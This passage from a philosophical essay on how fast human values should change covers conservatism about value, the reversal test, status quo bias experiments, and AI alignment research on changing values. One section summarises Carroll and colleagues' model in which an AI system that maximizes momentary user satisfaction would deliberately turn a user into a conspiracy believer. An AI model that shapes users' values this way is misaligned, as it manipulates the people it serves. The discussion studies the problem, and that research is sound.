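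It is less clear whether the principle protects values apart from any practice. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) distinguishes Cohen's version of conservatism, which protects any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake, from two others. A society's compassion might qualify for protection under Cohen's version, if compassion is good apart from its effects.

Samuel Scheffler's version protects things that people value and that are worth valuing. If someone loves opera but doesn't mind whether their grandchildren love it too, this version would give them a reason to preserve opera houses but not the love of opera. Nebel's own version protects a thing when its survival is good for the thing itself. That makes sense for a person, and perhaps for a friendship or an ecosystem. But it is hard to see what could be good for an attitude such as patriotism, as opposed to the people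 and communities who have it.

People may also care more about keeping a kind of thing than about keeping each example of it. Nebel observes that we would gladly exchange one pleasant sensation for a more pleasant one, but might regret losing our capacity for sexual pleasure even if we enjoyed intellectual pleasures more as a result. Similarly, someone might accept that new music will replace the music they love, but dread a world in which nobody cares about music.

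Seana Shiffrin's *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, a comment published in Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), goes further. It suggests that the prospect of humanity's end dismays us more because people would no longer value anything than because particular projects would fail. If this is right, little is lost when our descendants care deeply about worthwhile things we don't care about, but nearly everything is lost in the world Grace feared, where nobody is left to enjoy anything.

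Cohen's view allows valuable things to change. He wanted All Souls College in Oxford to remain *what* it is, which is compatible with changes to *how* it is. Pugh and colleagues note that the college kept its identity when it installed plumbing and electricity, but that turning its chapel into a gym would threaten it. They call a change "organic" if it respects a thing's existing value and doesn't break people's sense of its history. An organic change can be quick, since electricians could wire the college unobtrusively in a week. But an incongruous glass tower in the main quadrangle would not be organic even if it were built gradually. A moral tradition might similarly survive a rapid reform that its members recognize as true to it, or disappear through a long series of small compromises. So even if Cohen's reason protects some values, speed is only a rough guide to whether a change threatens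 them.

### What the reason implies about speed

Cohen's view can justify keeping intelligence at its present level because both higher and lower levels would disturb existing ways of life. But people lose more of what they value each year when values change faster, so the same conservatism gives a reason to slow value change rather than keep it at its present speed.

In the made-up curve used earlier, W(r) = 1.2r − r², r is the speed of value change, r = 1 is the present speed, and the best speed is 0.6. Subtracting 0.2r for the existing things that people lose through change lowers the best speed to 0.5. Someone whom Cohen persuades should therefore want slower change than they wanted before, but the argument gives them no reason to keep the present speed.

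The same is true if history is what makes existing things worth keeping. In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Reuben Sass argues that people who judge acts by their consequences can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as a source of value. Pugh and colleagues also find that history matters more than mere existence. If Michelangelo had only just finished *Eve* and wanted to destroy it to make something better, the case for letting him would be much stronger than with *David*. Suppose every custom lasts sixty years and new ones begin at regular intervals. The average existing custom is then thirty years old. If customs lasted only thirty years, the average would be fifteen, and people would lose less history with each custom but would also have less history around them.

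A person could use Cohen's argument to defend the present speed if they valued the pace of life itself, as some people love a city where something is always changing. But they would have to value it a great deal. On the same curve, before any subtraction, slowing slightly from r = 1 gains about 0.8 per unit of speed. For the present speed to be best, losing the familiar pace would have to subtract at least 0.8 per unit. A freeze would then subtract 0.8 for the lost pace alone, four times the 0.2 by which the present speed beats a freeze on all other grounds.

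Cohen's view gives a reason against freezing values. Many people value existing practices such as scientific research, satire and movements for social reform. These practices could not survive in their present form if nobody's values could ever change, but they could survive if values changed 10% more slowly.

People can also give up one value to conserve something they value more. Pugh and colleagues imagine Charles, whose pathological envy threatens his marriage. When therapy fails, he takes a drug that reduces his envy. Pugh and colleagues think he may be conserving something more valuable than what he loses. Parents who abandon a religious prejudice to avoid losing their daughter do much the same. Even setting justice aside, a conservative in Cohen's sense has no reason to oppose every change in values.

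Travis Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the conservative reason on the pain of breaking attachments. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, which gives them a reason to favour those things over new ones that nobody is attached to. On this account, the way values change matters. Few attachments break when old customs fade because the people who loved them die and the young never take them up, but many break when people must abandon the customs they grew up with in middle age. Quigley's reason therefore supports a limit on change per lifetime rather than per year.

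### Can every generation use the same reason?

Pugh and colleagues note that if human beings had been very different, Cohen's argument would have supported preserving that other nature. The same applies to values. On Cohen's view, people in 1500 had a reason to keep what was valuable in their way of life, just as we do with ours and our descendants will with theirs.

We can prefer our values to another generation's while that generation prefers its own, without inconsistency. Nebel's answer to this kind of apparent inconsistency, drawn from behavioural economics, is that each preference is relative to a starting point, and nobody holds both from the same starting point at once. Parents who love their own children more than their neighbours' don't contradict neighbours who do the reverse. So the successive voters Hanson imagines, each refusing the next great change, need not all be biased.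 Each could have a real reason to vote no, though other reasons might outweigh it.

Every generation can have this reason, so it can't show that one generation's values are better than another's. People in 1500 could have cited it against the changes that led to our values, just as we can cite it against the changes that will lead to our descendants' values.

Injustice limits what a generation can defend in this way. Nebel discusses Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. Slavery is bad, so conservatism gives no reason to preserve it, and Nebel thinks injustice usually matters more than the loss of valuable things. Cohen's principle protects what is valuable, not whatever people think is valuable, so it would not have justified slavery even if the Egyptians sincerely believed slavery was valuable. We therefore can't apply the principle to their values or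 our own without choosing a standard of evaluation.

A generation's contentment with its values doesn't show that they are good. Nebel separates the benefits of having a preference from the merits of what a person prefers. Someone who failed as a dancer may be happier if they come to prefer painting, but this doesn't show that a painter's life is better for them. Similarly, people may be happier if they accept the values they inherit, even if those values are poor.

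People also need time to become attached to new values. Nebel imagines that All Souls becomes a Christian rock label and hosts children's birthday parties, and that its fellows can immediately reverse the change. Cohen's principle gives them some reason to keep the new college, provided it still has some value, and no reason to restore the old one, which is a strange result for a conservative principle. Scheffler's version handles the case better, because nobody is yet attached to the new college and many people are still attached to the old one. Their attachments may shift over the years, and Nebel thinks it implausible that people should stay loyal forever to what they first valued.

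Applied to value drift, Scheffler's version gives older people a reason to resist a change, and perhaps to reverse it soon afterwards. A century later, perhaps nobody will have that reason. According to a lecture handout published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Scheffler thinks that traditions let people see themselves as "custodians" of values for the future. Custodians have a reason to pass their values on, but their successors may not share the attachment that would give them a reason to keep those values. Scheffler's version also has the odd consequence that the objection would disappear when change was fastest, because people would have no reason of this kind to preserve customs that came and went before anyone could become attached to them.

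### Attempts that backfire

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord should restate the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He also argues that they overlooked one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. He remarks that Nebel, perhaps without noticing, redescribes it as a test for *irrational* status quo bias. The wording matters because evidence that someone favours an option for being the existing one isn't evidence that they are wrong to favour it.

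Clarke distinguishes the danger that cognitive enhancement succeeds but has harmful side effects from the danger that the attempt backfires. He thinks no opponent of enhancement had explicitly done so before. The distinction affects what people must prove under the reversal test, because Bostrom and Ord's curve shows how good each level would be once a society had reached it. A critic might agree that a better level exists and still doubt that anyone can reach it safely.

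Suppose an attempt to move the parameter one way succeeds with probability 1 − q, bringing a gain g, and otherwise backfires, bringing a loss h. The attempt is worth making only if (1 − q)g is greater than qh. If the loss would be four times the gain, the chance of failure must be below one in five. The same could be true of attempts to move the parameter the other way. A person could then reject attempts in both directions without believing that the present level is a local optimum.

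Bostrom and Ord can reply that they assumed a safe method, and that unexpected benefits count too, as in their example of the *Australopithecus* tribe. Clarke disputes the example. A cleverer *Australopithecus* would probably have lived longer, but Clarke sees no good reason to think it would have been happier, because people in pre-industrial societies seem at least as happy as people in industrial ones.

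*Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* describes another reply to opponents of enhancement, based on political conservatism. Conservatives traditionally regard human beings as selfish, impulsive and prone to bad decisions, so their critics say they should welcome a chance to improve human nature. But anyone who thinks people regularly make bad decisions also has reason to expect them to bungle the improvement.

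Attempts to change the speed of value drift run a serious risk of backfiring, because nobody can set that speed directly. A government that bans new ideas may make them more attractive, and a campaign to hasten moral change may provoke a reaction that delays it. Someone could therefore think that values change 10% too fast and still oppose every drastic remedy. This is a good defence of leaving things alone, but not of the present speed, because if AI is about to make values change faster, leaving things alone will let the speed rise. The defence is also weaker against measures that can be reversed. For example, a legislature that regretted longer waiting periods for constitutional amendments could shorten them again.

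### Wisdom that nobody can explain

Bostrom and Ord treat a preference as suspect if the people who hold it can't explain it. Joel Janhonen (2023) questions this in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*. In Janhonen's view, people judge by intuition first and reason afterwards, and evolution gave them their intuitions because these worked well enough overall. When people don't understand the indirect effects of a change, keeping to established practice is usually safer. Unease about change may therefore contain practical wisdom even if it is sometimes wrong and nobody can say what it is for. People may discover the reasons for a convention only after they have abandoned it.

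Janhonen thinks it is unclear who should bear the burden of proof. People could trust their established ways of judging until someone shows that those ways do harm, or they could insist on explicit reasons for everything. He argues that human beings haven't fundamentally changed, so many of their social instincts may still be sound.

The reversal test depends on how often people with good grounds for their view can't explain them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the people who reject a change in both directions are biased and half have good grounds, and that 90% of the biased people can't explain their view. If only 30% of those with good grounds can't explain theirs, then someone who can't explain has a 75% chance of being biased. If Janhonen is right that good grounds are often hard to put into words, the 30% might be 80%, and the chance of bias falls to 53%. A failure to explain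 would then be almost no evidence of bias, since the chance was 50% to begin with.

Bostrom and Ord's best reply is that Janhonen's argument would also have counted against many changes that nearly everyone now welcomes, since people felt a similar unease about them. Someone who appeals to hidden wisdom can't say which cases contain it. Bostrom and Ord's conditions for trusting evolution also apply here, because an instinct that suited small groups of foragers may be a poor guide to institutions that foragers never had.

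Janhonen says more about speed than Nebel or Cohen does. He describes attachment to the status quo as a natural caution that favours slow change over rapid change, and suggests that it may help societies avoid both stagnation and upheaval. This could explain why people are uneasy about faster value drift. But the present speed already reflects both this caution and the pressure for change, so people who slow change further because they feel cautious may be counting the same caution twice. To justify this, they would need evidence that the pressure has grown while the caution has not. Hanson would say that this has happened. Even with that evidence, the argument would favour a slower speed than the present one.

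### Who has to prove what

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 that the reversal test puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. Those who warn about global warming have to show that the threat is real, but Nordmann complained that Bostrom and Ord ask people who see no need to prepare for a speculative future of enhancement to prove that they are unbiased. He compared this with creationists who want equal treatment for their doctrine because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. Clarke answers that biologists have overwhelming evidence for evolution, whereas opponents of cognitive enhancement have no comparable evidence.

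Nordmann also thought that the test offers a false choice between believing that human nature can't be improved and endorsing enhancement. Bostrom and Ord have a good reply, since anyone who thinks it's too early to judge can decline to answer. This objection is even weaker against a test of value drift, because values have changed throughout history and asking about the speed of change doesn't require belief in a speculative technology.

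His deeper objection was to treating human beings as collections of parameters that can be adjusted one at a time, and he thought this mistake was even plainer in the double reversal test. Christian Weidemann also criticized the double test in 2009, when writing on the burden of proof in applied ethics, and Clarke had found no published work in which a philosopher applied it. Bostrom and Ord can reply that they ask about overall consequences, which include each parameter's effects on the others.

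For value drift, though, Nordmann's deeper objection has some force. A society can't slow value change without altering something else, such as its schools, its media or the length of people's lives. A person might welcome slower change if it came from longer lives but reject it if it came from censorship, so their answer to a question about speed alone would mean little. The test should therefore specify the means as well as the speed. A person who rejects both censorship to slow change and compulsory re-education to speed it up has good reasons unrelated to speed. The test becomes informative when the means are mild in both directions, such as slightly longer or shorter terms of office for judges.

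## Objecting to the direction or the process, not the speed

Some people who complain that values are changing too fast would not mind the pace if they liked where values were going. Others would accept a change they disliked if people had come to it freely. Both groups can reject both faster value change and a freeze without thinking the present speed is special. But they need some way to tell a good direction or process from a merely familiar one.

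### A random walk or an arc

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) contrasts two theories of how values change over time. In both, a society holds each of 26 values, A to Z, to a degree between −1 and +1. One society might value racial equality at +0.8, while another, whose members think people ought to favour their own race, might value it at −0.3. On the random walk theory, these numbers shift up and down by chance, and people endorse whatever values they end up with. On the arc of history theory, there is a best set of values, and societies tend to approach it slowly and with setbacks.

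The two theories predict different histories. If the best level of value A is +0.8, societies that start near that level should stay near it or soon return. A society that starts at −0.6 should rise toward it, perhaps through −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.2. On the random walk theory, no level should be hard to leave, and trends in different societies should often run in opposite directions. To tell which theory is right, researchers would have to measure the moral values of many cultures over centuries or millennia. Schwitzgebel admits this would be difficult to do well, and the surveys that track values today go back only a few decades.

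Even good data would be hard to interpret. One of Schwitzgebel's readers describes a random walk with momentum, in which a society that has moved one way for some time will probably keep going. Its history would look like an arc even though chance had picked the direction. Schwitzgebel agrees, and for this reason would rather compare trends between cultures than within one. But cultures copy one another, so ten societies that move together may not be ten independent pieces of evidence. Random steps will also tend to bring a society at +0.9 back towards the middle of the scale, even if the middle is no better, because there is little room above it and a lot below. If societies kept returning to a level near one end, that would be much better evidence of an arc.

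Values could also move in a consistent direction without becoming more moral. The philosopher Francois Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that values might converge on whatever capitalism favours. Another reader, Mike McNally, thinks history favours the norms that best organize a society around the technology of its time. On this view, slavery worked well when human and animal muscle supplied most of the energy, but became a handicap once production needed large educated classes. By the same reasoning, a technology that made most human work unnecessary could reverse the change in values. McNally doubts that AI will do this, because a few billionaires ruling a permanent slave class would probably lose out to a society that shared education and work more widely.

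### Looking back from the present

Many people are confident that values have improved. As Schwitzgebel points out, parents have named countless children after Alexander the Great, whose main achievement was aggressive warfare, and Julius Caesar's mass killings barely harmed his reputation. Most people now condemn such warfare and killing. But people nearly always prefer their own values when they judge by them, and an ancient Spartan would think ours had gone wrong.

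Past change would look like progress even if values had followed a random walk. Because distance on such a walk grows with the square root of time, a society of four hundred years ago would usually be about twice as far from our values as one of a hundred years ago. We would see values move closer to ours over past centuries and further away over future ones. People who think past change was progress and dread future change could be right about both, but they would have the same opinions if values had changed at random.

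People's approval of past changes in values is weak evidence that the changes were good, because those changes shaped the people judging them. Their disapproval is stronger evidence, because their upbringing is less likely to explain it. For example, someone raised with modern values might conclude that we treat old people worse than our ancestors did. Nostalgia could still explain that judgment, since Schwitzgebel notes that people have always complained that the young fall short of an imagined past. The opinion of people the changes did not shape would be even more useful, which is why Carlsmith wanted to know what the ancient Greeks would think on reflection.

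Some philosophers who hope for moral progress also give little weight to the record so far. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people will come to share an accurate view of what is best and be motivated to promote it. It rejects two arguments for optimism, one based on how much people agree about morality today and the other on past moral progress.

### When direction favours a freeze

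A simple model shows what someone has to believe about direction in order to reject a freeze. The figures are invented and come from none of these writers. Suppose that a society's values are 10 units away from the best ones, and let r be the speed of value change in units per century. In a century, change at speed r closes r units of the gap, but it also moves values about at random. The loss is the squared distance from the best values that we should expect at the end of the century. Random steps add to this in proportion to their number, and here they add 12 for each unit of speed:

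Loss = (10 − r)² + 12r

| Speed r | Loss from the remaining gap | Loss from random movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a freeze) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| 8 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The best speed is 4. Any speed above 8 is worse than a freeze, even though values would on average arrive exactly where they should at a speed of 10. Someone who accepts these figures has a good reason to reject both a freeze and very fast change, but no reason to favour the present speed unless it is 4.

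If no part of the change is directed, the gap stays at 10 and the loss is 100 + 12r, so a freeze is always best. Anyone who rejects a freeze because of where values will end up must therefore believe that change is partly an improvement, and a small improvement may not be enough. Suppose each unit of change closes only a fraction d of a unit of the gap, so the loss is (10 − dr)² + 12r. A little change is then better than none only if d is more than 0.6. If random movement added 4 to the loss per unit of speed instead of 12, d would only need to be more than 0.2.

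Hanson can describe value drift as a random walk and oppose a freeze without contradicting himself, because his main reasons for opposing it, such as the danger of concentrated power, have little to do with where values end up.

The model also shows why people who object to the direction of change don't have to want it slower. If a society learned to steer better, so that random movement added 4 to the loss per unit of speed, the best speed would rise from 4 to 8 and the total loss would fall from 84 to 36. These people should want slower change when they can't steer, or when they need time to learn how. Grace made a similar argument to Hanson when she defended a delay.

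### How people come to change their values

An objection to process concerns how people acquire new values. In the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that human values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems increasingly affect how they change. Ammann holds that AI developers should ensure that AI neither changes values illegitimately nor prevents people from changing them legitimately. A freeze on values imposed by AI would fail the second condition.

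Ammann uses "legitimacy" to describe how a change happened, not whether the new values are good. This partly avoids the problem that old and new values give different standards for judging the change. A convert and their former self can agree that the conversion was forced, even if they disagree about whether it was an improvement.

Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates the music as a friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until an algorithm keeps recommending videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Daniel and Elsa both end up loving jazz, but of the two, only Daniel's change seems legitimate. Ammann thinks the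 main difference is self-determination, meaning how far people direct the process themselves and can slow, stop or reverse it. Finley's case is ambiguous because nobody coerced Finley, but the company designed its algorithm for profit and may have exploited a weakness for compulsive viewing.

Speed doesn't explain the difference. Daniel changed in only a few weeks, and Elsa's change would be no more legitimate if the cult had taken ten years to bring it about.

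Philosophers who write about dementia face a similar question. When we decide what is best for someone, we don't ordinarily consider what they used to care about. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) asks whether we should consider it when dementia has made a person lose their grip on things they once valued. Anyone inclined to say yes for dementia but no for an ordinary change in values thinks the cause of a change can affect how much authority the new values have.

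Ammann also distinguishes three kinds of value change. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one, as when Anna stops eating meat because she has come to care about animals. In development, a person adds a value and keeps the others, as when Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. In refinement, a person works out an existing value in more detail. For example, Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also means not misleading people with true ones.

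People who dread value drift usually have replacement in mind, but much value change is of the other two kinds. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, criticizes the assumption that new technology makes a whole society swap one set of values for another. Nickel's example is Jones, a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who builds a second life on the early internet and comes to prize open access and playful contact with strangers. Jones gives up no earlier value, because the situation is new and he is young. Tomašev and colleagues represent a person's values as a point in space. In that representation, Jones's change adds an axis and need not move the point along the old ones. A society could therefore change a great deal and lose little, though new interests compete with old ones for people's time.

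Nickel adds that groups within a society often change differently. During the sexual revolution in the United States, many evangelicals and African Americans went through other changes instead of the familiar one from chastity to sexual freedom. For many Black Americans, whose families had won control over having children only after slavery ended, birth control came with forced sterilization and a stigma on Black fertility. Someone who objects to the direction of a society's values may need to say whose values they mean.

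### Assistants that change the values they serve

If the process matters, AI systems that influence their users are a hard case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the usual model of an AI agent, a single reward function scores each action. In this one, the score depends on the user's state of mind, which the agent's actions can change, so the user may later score the same action differently.

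Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob originally wants never to see them, even if he later becomes a believer. After seeing them once, he becomes a believer and always wants to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values, so two exposures total zero and three total +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

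Making the system serve Bob's original values, the obvious remedy, can lock those values in. If Bob was already a believer when training began, the system will keep him one, and will bring him back if he changes his mind. In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his first ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. So serving people's initial values doesn't even guarantee that those values survive.

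Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose values can change.

| Values the system serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's values at the end | The objections of earlier selves count for nothing |
| The person's values at the start | Values may be locked in, or the person may end up miserable |
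| The values the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
| Values at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | Often the system can do almost nothing |
| Values at each moment, with no planning ahead | The system is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
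| All the values the person could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues found that every definition either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose values may change.

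Carroll and colleagues' result is a problem for anyone who hopes to define a legitimate process without judging values. They observe that if we keep the numbers in an example like Bob's but change the story, the influence may seem desirable. Suppose a boy dreads piano lessons but would come to love them. The scores could be the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the lessons. Those people must be relying on something the scores leave out, such as how the teaching works, or simply the belief that music is good and conspiracy theories are not.

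The more cautious definitions also favour the status quo, in one of the two senses that the double reversal test separates, because they compare everything with what would happen if the system did nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this risks privileging inaction, and say that people's values would not necessarily evolve well without AI. Bob might have found the conspiracy theories by himself, and a system that must never change how his views would have developed could not help him abandon them.

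### Does argument change values?

Hanson has a different objection to judging value change by its process. If value change comes mostly from competition and new circumstances, and little from argument, then most of the changes that produced our own values will fail a demanding standard of legitimacy. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a podcast conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he says people pick up what is in their heads quickly, from parents or films, without considering the alternatives. People who object that AI would change values without good reasons may have acquired the values they want to protect in much the same way.

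The evidence that argument has done better than this is poor. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine the claim that moral progress often happens because many people reason their way to better beliefs. They focus on the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who think that people notice when they are treating similar cases differently and then revise one of their judgments. Kumar and Campbell support this with three papers on trolley dilemmas, in which one person's death would save five others. In one experiment, participants were more likely to give the same verdict on pushing a man to his death and diverting a trolley if they read about the push first. Rehren and Blunden reply that psychologists have other explanations for such effects, and that trolley dilemmas reveal little about how people came to accept racial equality or gay relationships.

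Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. That doesn't establish Hanson's view, since a lack of evidence that reasoning matters isn't evidence that it doesn't. They also set aside indirect causes, such as a few people reasoning their way to a new belief that then spreads through law, economic pressure, the prestige of those who hold it, or the wish to fit in. Even if reasoning were the main cause of only 1% of individual changes of mind, it could still have determined the direction of the other 99%.

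A strict process view runs into trouble if a few reformers thought hard about an injustice and everyone else followed the new fashion, because most people then did not determine their own change of values. A more plausible standard would require only that people be free to question a change and reverse it. Many past changes would meet that standard, though forced religious conversions would not. Even if values have often changed through bad processes, people need not accept more of the same, just as citizens can insist on elections even though most states owe their borders partly to conquest.

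### Values that survive reflection

Another reply to Hanson is that the origin of a value matters less than whether people would keep it after learning where it came from and thinking it over. A woman whose parents nagged her into honesty may decide, on reflection, that they were right. This standard lets people keep many carelessly acquired values, though reflection may also lead them to give some up.

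It is hard to say which conditions count as proper reflection. In an online discussion of value drift, one participant accepts that better information might lead people to better values, but says that values also depend on many other things. People value different things when they are rich or poor, angry, sad or calm, working or relaxing, and the participant sees no reason to treat the values they hold in any one of these conditions as the true ones. Bob's case raises the same difficulty, because he would probably endorse his belief in conspiracies if he reflected on it after the system had changed him.

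Defenders of reflection can look for judgments that hold under many conditions instead of picking one set. If people reject slavery whether they are calm or angry, rich or poor, and before and after hearing the arguments, defenders don't need to choose among those conditions to settle the matter. People's taste for formal manners may depend more on the conditions. Forethought argues that even under reasonably good conditions we should not expect everyone to converge on promoting what is best. If so, reflection would leave many changes in values undecided, but it could still rule out some of the worst.

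Hanson accepts part of what this reply depends on. He told Callard that we can coherently question any one value while holding others fixed, just as we question beliefs. Callard doubts that this goes far enough. She argues that when two values conflict, a person has to decide between them by some further value, which then goes unquestioned. She also argues that values cannot be tested for truth as beliefs can, because to value something is also to want it and to have feelings about it. Callard thinks people improve their values instead by coming to value more fully something they already value, so that other things may fade into the background. Daniel's efforts with jazz are a small example. On this account, a change can be an improvement without anyone first identifying the true values.

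### Checking these views for bias

People who object to the direction of value change can be biased too. If they think that nearly every change before their time was an improvement and nearly every change after it will be a decline, they are claiming that values peak in their own lifetime. If the best values were equally likely to come in any of forty generations, the chance that they came in this one would be 2.5%. People in every generation would have the same impression even if values changed at random, so the impression can't support the claim. A person can answer the charge of bias by naming a respect in which today's values are worse than older ones, or a future change that would surprise them but that they would still count as progress. They can also point to something that has recently altered the direction of change, as Hanson does when he says that selection between cultures has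 weakened.

We can test an objection to a process by keeping the process the same and varying the result. Imagine that a video feed makes teenagers in one town more tolerant of religious minorities, and that the same feed with different clips makes teenagers in another town less tolerant. A person who calls only the second case manipulation is objecting to the direction of the change, and should defend that objection instead. Ammann's view does well on this test. It would forbid pressing a magic button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had some way to back out, and Ammann accepts that this means giving up some good changes.

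The reversal test itself also applies when the parameter is people's control over their own values. Suppose someone opposes AI assistants because the assistants would reduce this control. That person passes the test if they would welcome an increase, for instance through stricter limits on advertising to children, or schools that taught several moral traditions. If they think people now have exactly the right amount of control, they need to explain why. They could reply that nobody can choose their first values, since choosing requires having some values already. That is a good reason why control can't be complete, but it would hold just as well if people had somewhat more control than they have today.

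It also helps to imagine that the familiar process is the new one. Suppose AI assistants had guided people's moral development for three hundred years, and someone proposed handing the job to parents, newspapers and advertisers. A person who would then defend the assistants because they were established has no real objection to how assistants change values. But someone might still prefer parents and newspapers because they disagree with one another and are easier to escape than a single assistant that millions of people consult. That reason doesn't depend on which process came first, and it would apply equally to a single newspaper that everyone read.

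## Experiments on status quo bias and on judging changed values

People can imagine that a familiar thing is new and say whether they would still choose it, but it is hard to know whether their answer is honest. Economists and psychologists avoid this problem by changing which option people already have, or think they have, and checking whether their choices change too. Most of these experiments are about mugs, investments or electricity, but a few are more closely related to values.

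### Choices between goods

Bostrom and Ord cite an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, reported in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989). Knetsch gave coffee mugs to 76 students, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to swap each mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. Students only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper to trade, but 89% kept the mug. Another 87 students started with the chocolate, and 90% of them kept it. A further 55 started with neither and chose between the two, and 56% took the mug. If the groups were alike, at least 79% of students would have kept whichever item they were given.

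Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their gifts. An experiment described by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) in *Anomalies* casts some doubt on this explanation. In a class of 63 students, half received pens and the rest received a token for an unspecified gift. Everyone ranked six possible gifts by attractiveness and then chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. 56% of the pen owners chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others, but the owners had not ranked pens as more attractive than the others had. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that owning a thing mainly makes it painful to give up.

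If people feel the same about values, they may hate to lose a custom even if they don't think it is better than its replacement. Researchers should therefore ask people to rate the old and new customs as well as choose between them.

Many later studies have repeated Knetsch's result. But the economists Heffetz and List, who have tested it themselves, note that the effect may shrink or disappear among people who have experience of markets or whom researchers have trained to trade, and under some experimental procedures. People get little practice at trading one speed of value change for another, so experience is unlikely to reduce the effect there.

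In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested choices in which nobody owned anything, using questionnaires given to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose between four investments. In other versions, much of the inheritance is already in one of the four, and the student reads that the costs of switching are insignificant.

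| Investment | Chose it when it was the existing one | Chose it when there was no existing one | Chose it when another was the existing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every investment was most popular when it was the existing one, although fewer than fifty students saw each of those versions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser combined the answers to six such questions and estimated that if two options would otherwise split the votes evenly, making one of them the status quo raises its share to 59%. Its share would fall to 41% if the other option were the status quo, so about three in ten of the people who choose the status quo in such a case do so because of its position. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference, so it should matter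 most for people who have no firm view about how fast values ought to change.

After the experiments, most students readily accepted that people in general behave this way, but were slightly sceptical that they did so themselves. Someone who sincerely denies being biased about value drift may therefore be wrong, so it helps to have a test that doesn't depend on introspection.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also describe a small West German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners offered scores of layouts, and the townspeople chose one very like the old town's winding streets, which had developed over centuries without a plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this choice to status quo bias. Cohen could reply that the townspeople were saving what they could of a place they valued, and the story fits either explanation. The students in the experiment had no such history with their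 hypothetical bonds, so their answers are much better evidence of bias.

### A replication and a survey of customers

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions with American participants recruited online, in two rounds of 311 and 316 people. They preregistered their plans, and participants had to show that they knew which option was the status quo before they could answer. The bias appeared clearly in a question about dividing a road safety budget and in one about choosing between college jobs. Results from a question about an investment portfolio supported it overall, but the differences for two of the four investments were not statistically significant.

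The exception was a question about the colour of a new car, where Xiao and colleagues found little or no bias, although the original study had found a lot. They suggest that changing the colour costs nothing and carries almost no uncertainty, since the buyer only has to tell the dealer. A person who changes jobs may have to move house and make new friends, and can't be sure of liking the new college. If this explanation is right, part of what researchers call status quo bias is a sensible response to burdens and risks that were not specified in the question. Faster or slower value change has such burdens and risks too, so we should expect people to favour the present speed partly for good reasons, and simply asking them which speed they prefer could not separate those reasons from bias.

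The study that looks most like a test of speed is *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991), a field survey of how customers value a reliable electricity supply. As Kahneman and colleagues describe it, the Californian customers surveyed fell into two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each customer ranked six combinations of reliability and price, including their own, and was told that the answers would help decide company policy.

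In the group with reliable service, 60.2% ranked their own combination first, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's service, even at a 30% lower price. In the group with frequent power cuts, 58.3% ranked their own combination first, and only 5.8% would have paid 30% more for the reliable service. Most respondents in each group preferred the level they already had, which under the reversal test is grounds for suspecting status quo bias.

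But nobody assigned these customers to their groups at random. Kahneman and colleagues say that the groups differed little in income or electricity use, but they can't rule out that people had learned to live with power cuts or come to enjoy them. People might similarly have adjusted to the speed of value change they grew up with. If people in faster- and slower-changing societies each preferred their own speed, adjustment could explain the preference just as well as status quo bias could.

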